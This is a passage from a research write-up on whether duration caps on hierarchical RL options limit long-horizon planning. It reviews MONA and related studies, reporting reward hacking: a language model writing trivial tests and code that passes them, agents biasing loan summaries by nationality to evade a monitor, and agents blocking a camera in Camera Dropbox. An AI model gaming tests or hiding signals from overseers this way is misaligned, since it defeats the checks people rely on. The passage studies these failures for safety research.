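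Both effects could arise with options, though nobody appears to have tested this. A researcher who trains several capped agents and keeps the one with the highest full-episode return applies a weak form of the same selection. The Q-learning effect needs something the agent can't observe, which in Krueger and colleagues' game was the previous action. In the corridor, the agent sees its position, so this effect shouldn't arise.

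Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that none of them benefits from its own earlier actions. This reduced cooperation to near the level of plain training in most settings, but cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten agents and frequent selection. Context swapping didn't work in their simulation of a news recommender.

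Other work suggests that a short horizon only partly limits behaviour. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), shortening the horizon removes some incentives to influence people's preferences but not all of them, and lengthening it can sometimes remove an incentive. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues constructed a decision problem where an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The first agent does better because the choice that looks best immediately happens to be best in the end. Similarly, an agent may complete the first part of a long plan because that part happens to earn reward within its horizon.

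*h1* (2025) analyses a simplified model of long reasoning tasks in which training at short horizons makes longer ones learnable. This is weak evidence about a fixed duration limit, because the training horizon grows in stages, but it suggests that a skill an option learns within its own span can be useful in a much longer task.

### Asking an overseer to judge each option

An overseer's judgement can replace the value that the cut removes. *MONA* stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Instead of the expected sum of all future rewards, the agent maximises

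r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Applied to options, r_I would be the reward from one run and r_A the overseer's judgement of that run. An overseer who wants the agent to reach the end of the corridor can approve each ten steps forward, and the agent will walk all 40. Chaining remains possible, but the foresight behind it comes from the overseer.

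Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval doesn't depend on what happens later, such an agent has no incentive to influence states or rewards after the current step. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making an action look more useful than it is.

The MONA experiments were about *reward hacking*, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. In each one, ordinary reinforcement learning received the same step-by-step judgements as MONA, so the two differed only in their horizon.

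In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their correctness but not their coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. Across ten seeds, the MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

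In the second, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The data were designed so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could earn an average reward of at most 0.4. Ordinary agents exceeded this by writing more negative summaries for one nationality, which the monitor hardly ever penalised. MONA agents reached roughly 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not affect their performance.

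In the third, Camera Dropbox, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in two boxes and collect twice the reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used data released with the original study to calculate how often agents did this, and also tried approval from classifiers trained to recognise intended and hacking behaviour.

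| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row comes from a small pilot that mostly used one seed per setting. That run trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. As Heath points out, an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to hack it, so the zero doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

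These results also show that an overseer's approval of each option isn't enough if the agent still learns from the full return. The ordinary agents learned to satisfy the judgement of each step while exploiting the steps' combined effect. Approval based on outcomes can fail too. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each loan summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, the agent went back to encoding nationality.

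MONA doesn't prevent hacking within a single step. In Camera Dropbox, if one judgement covers a ten-step option, the agent may have time to block the camera and push in both boxes before the next one. Hacking became more common in this environment as the training horizon grew, though longer horizons remained safe when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera. A cap would therefore have to be shorter than the quickest harmful plan, whose length the designer usually won't know.

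How much performance MONA loses depends on the quality of the approval. With perfect estimates of future value, MONA finds the best policy. With estimates based on an expert's policy, it does at least as well as the expert. It doesn't reward a good strategy if the overseer can't see the strategy's value. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems because they consider the risks from those systems limited.

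### How a plan survives the end of an option

A plan can carry over from one option to the next through the state of the environment. In Camera Dropbox, one option can block the camera and end, and a later option that finds it blocked can push in both boxes. Cutting the bootstrapping removes the first option's incentive to block the camera, but if the camera is blocked anyway, the second option can still collect the extra reward within its own duration.

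In the loan task, the second step never sees the original application, so it has to get its information from the summary. Early in training, the ordinary agents wrote summaries that would also have swayed an untrained model. Later, their own decision step became better than the untrained model at reading the hidden signal. Two options could learn to coordinate in the same way, with one leaving a signal that the other learns to read.

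An agent can also use its internal memory to carry progress from one option to the next. Clearing the memory whenever an option ends would prevent this, but it would also erase useful information, such as which doorways are blocked. The designer can't reset the environment without undoing the agent's work, since even the agent's position in the corridor is progress from earlier options.

### Why a limit on one level may not bind the next

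In a deeper hierarchy, a higher-level option can hold the plan without ever reaching its own duration limit. *Learning Abstract Options* (Riemer, Liu and Tesauro, 2018) extended option-critic to any number of levels. With three levels, the top policy picks a high-level option, which picks low-level options, which pick actions. A high-level option can end only when the low-level option below it has ended, and even then it continues with probability 1 − β, where β is the termination probability given by its own termination function.

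Suppose a cap ends every low-level option after ten steps, and the high-level option has a 5% chance of ending each time a low-level option ends. The high-level option then lasts for 20 low-level options on average, or 200 steps. The cap forces a new low-level choice every ten steps, but it doesn't end the high-level option.

Most of the other rules have the same gap if they apply only to the lowest level:

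- A ban lets a high-level option persist while it alternates between low-level ones.
- A charge makes each low-level ending more expensive, but the high-level option can continue for as long as it is worth the price.
- Cutting the low-level option's values leaves the high-level option's values intact, and these can still include rewards hundreds of steps away.
- An overseer who sees only low-level options may approve each part of a plan without seeing the whole.

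A step budget has no such gap, because every level acts through the same steps.

Riemer and colleagues measured how long each level of a trained agent stayed with an option in 21 Atari games. High-level options lasted between 3.2 and 9.7 steps, depending on the game, and low-level ones between 1.5 and 7.8. In Tutankham, where options lasted longest at both levels, the high-level options lasted only about 24% longer than the low-level ones. The three-level agents had an average score of 13.1, compared with 10.6 for two-level agents. The experiment shows that the two levels can run on different timescales, but the agents had no duration cap, so it doesn't show what happens when a cap limits only one level.

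### An experiment to test the rules

Adding a second reward to the corridor would distinguish between most of these predictions. A reward of 0.01 would sit five steps behind the start, the reward of 1 would stay forty steps ahead, and reaching either would end the episode. An agent should turn back if it acts only on rewards within its ten-step span, and go forward if it acts on more distant ones.

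The experiment would use option-critic agents with four options each. In the main runs, β stays at zero so that only the cap ends options. Training episodes start in random cells so that every agent can discover both rewards. Test episodes start in the original cell and use no random exploration. Unless stated otherwise, the agents observe the step counter, their previous option and any remaining budget.

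| Condition | Expected choice |
|---|---|
| No cap | Forward |
| Cap of 10 | Forward |
| Cap and ban on re-selection | Forward, once a second option has learned to go forward |
| Cap and charge for forced ends | Forward if η is below about 0.27, back if it is higher |
| Cap and budget of 40 steps | Forward |
| Cap and budget of 39 steps | Back |
| Cap and cut bootstrapping, counter visible | Back |
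| Cap and cut bootstrapping, counter hidden | Forward |
| Cap and approval in place of later values | Whichever direction the overseer favours |

The main measure is the share of agents that reach the far end. Each condition also needs a control group trained without the far reward, because agents might move forward regardless of it. The result would count as chaining if agents continued past at least one forced termination and reached the far end at least 10 percentage points more often than the control group. With 350 seeds per group, as in Liu and Jing's maze experiments, the 95% interval for this difference would be at most about 7 points either way.

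Counting re-selections misses switches between two options that do the same thing, so the experiment should also record how similar the action probabilities of successive options are. If banning re-selection encourages duplicates, this similarity should rise during training. Total reward, option durations and the number of terminations would show each rule's drawbacks.

Further runs could let the agents learn the termination function β. They could also select agents by full-episode return, to see whether that selection brings chaining back when bootstrapping is cut. Camera Dropbox could be a second task, with a cap shorter than the time needed to block the camera and push in both boxes. Running three-level agents with each rule applied only to the lowest level would show whether a high-level option can continue the walk past the limit.
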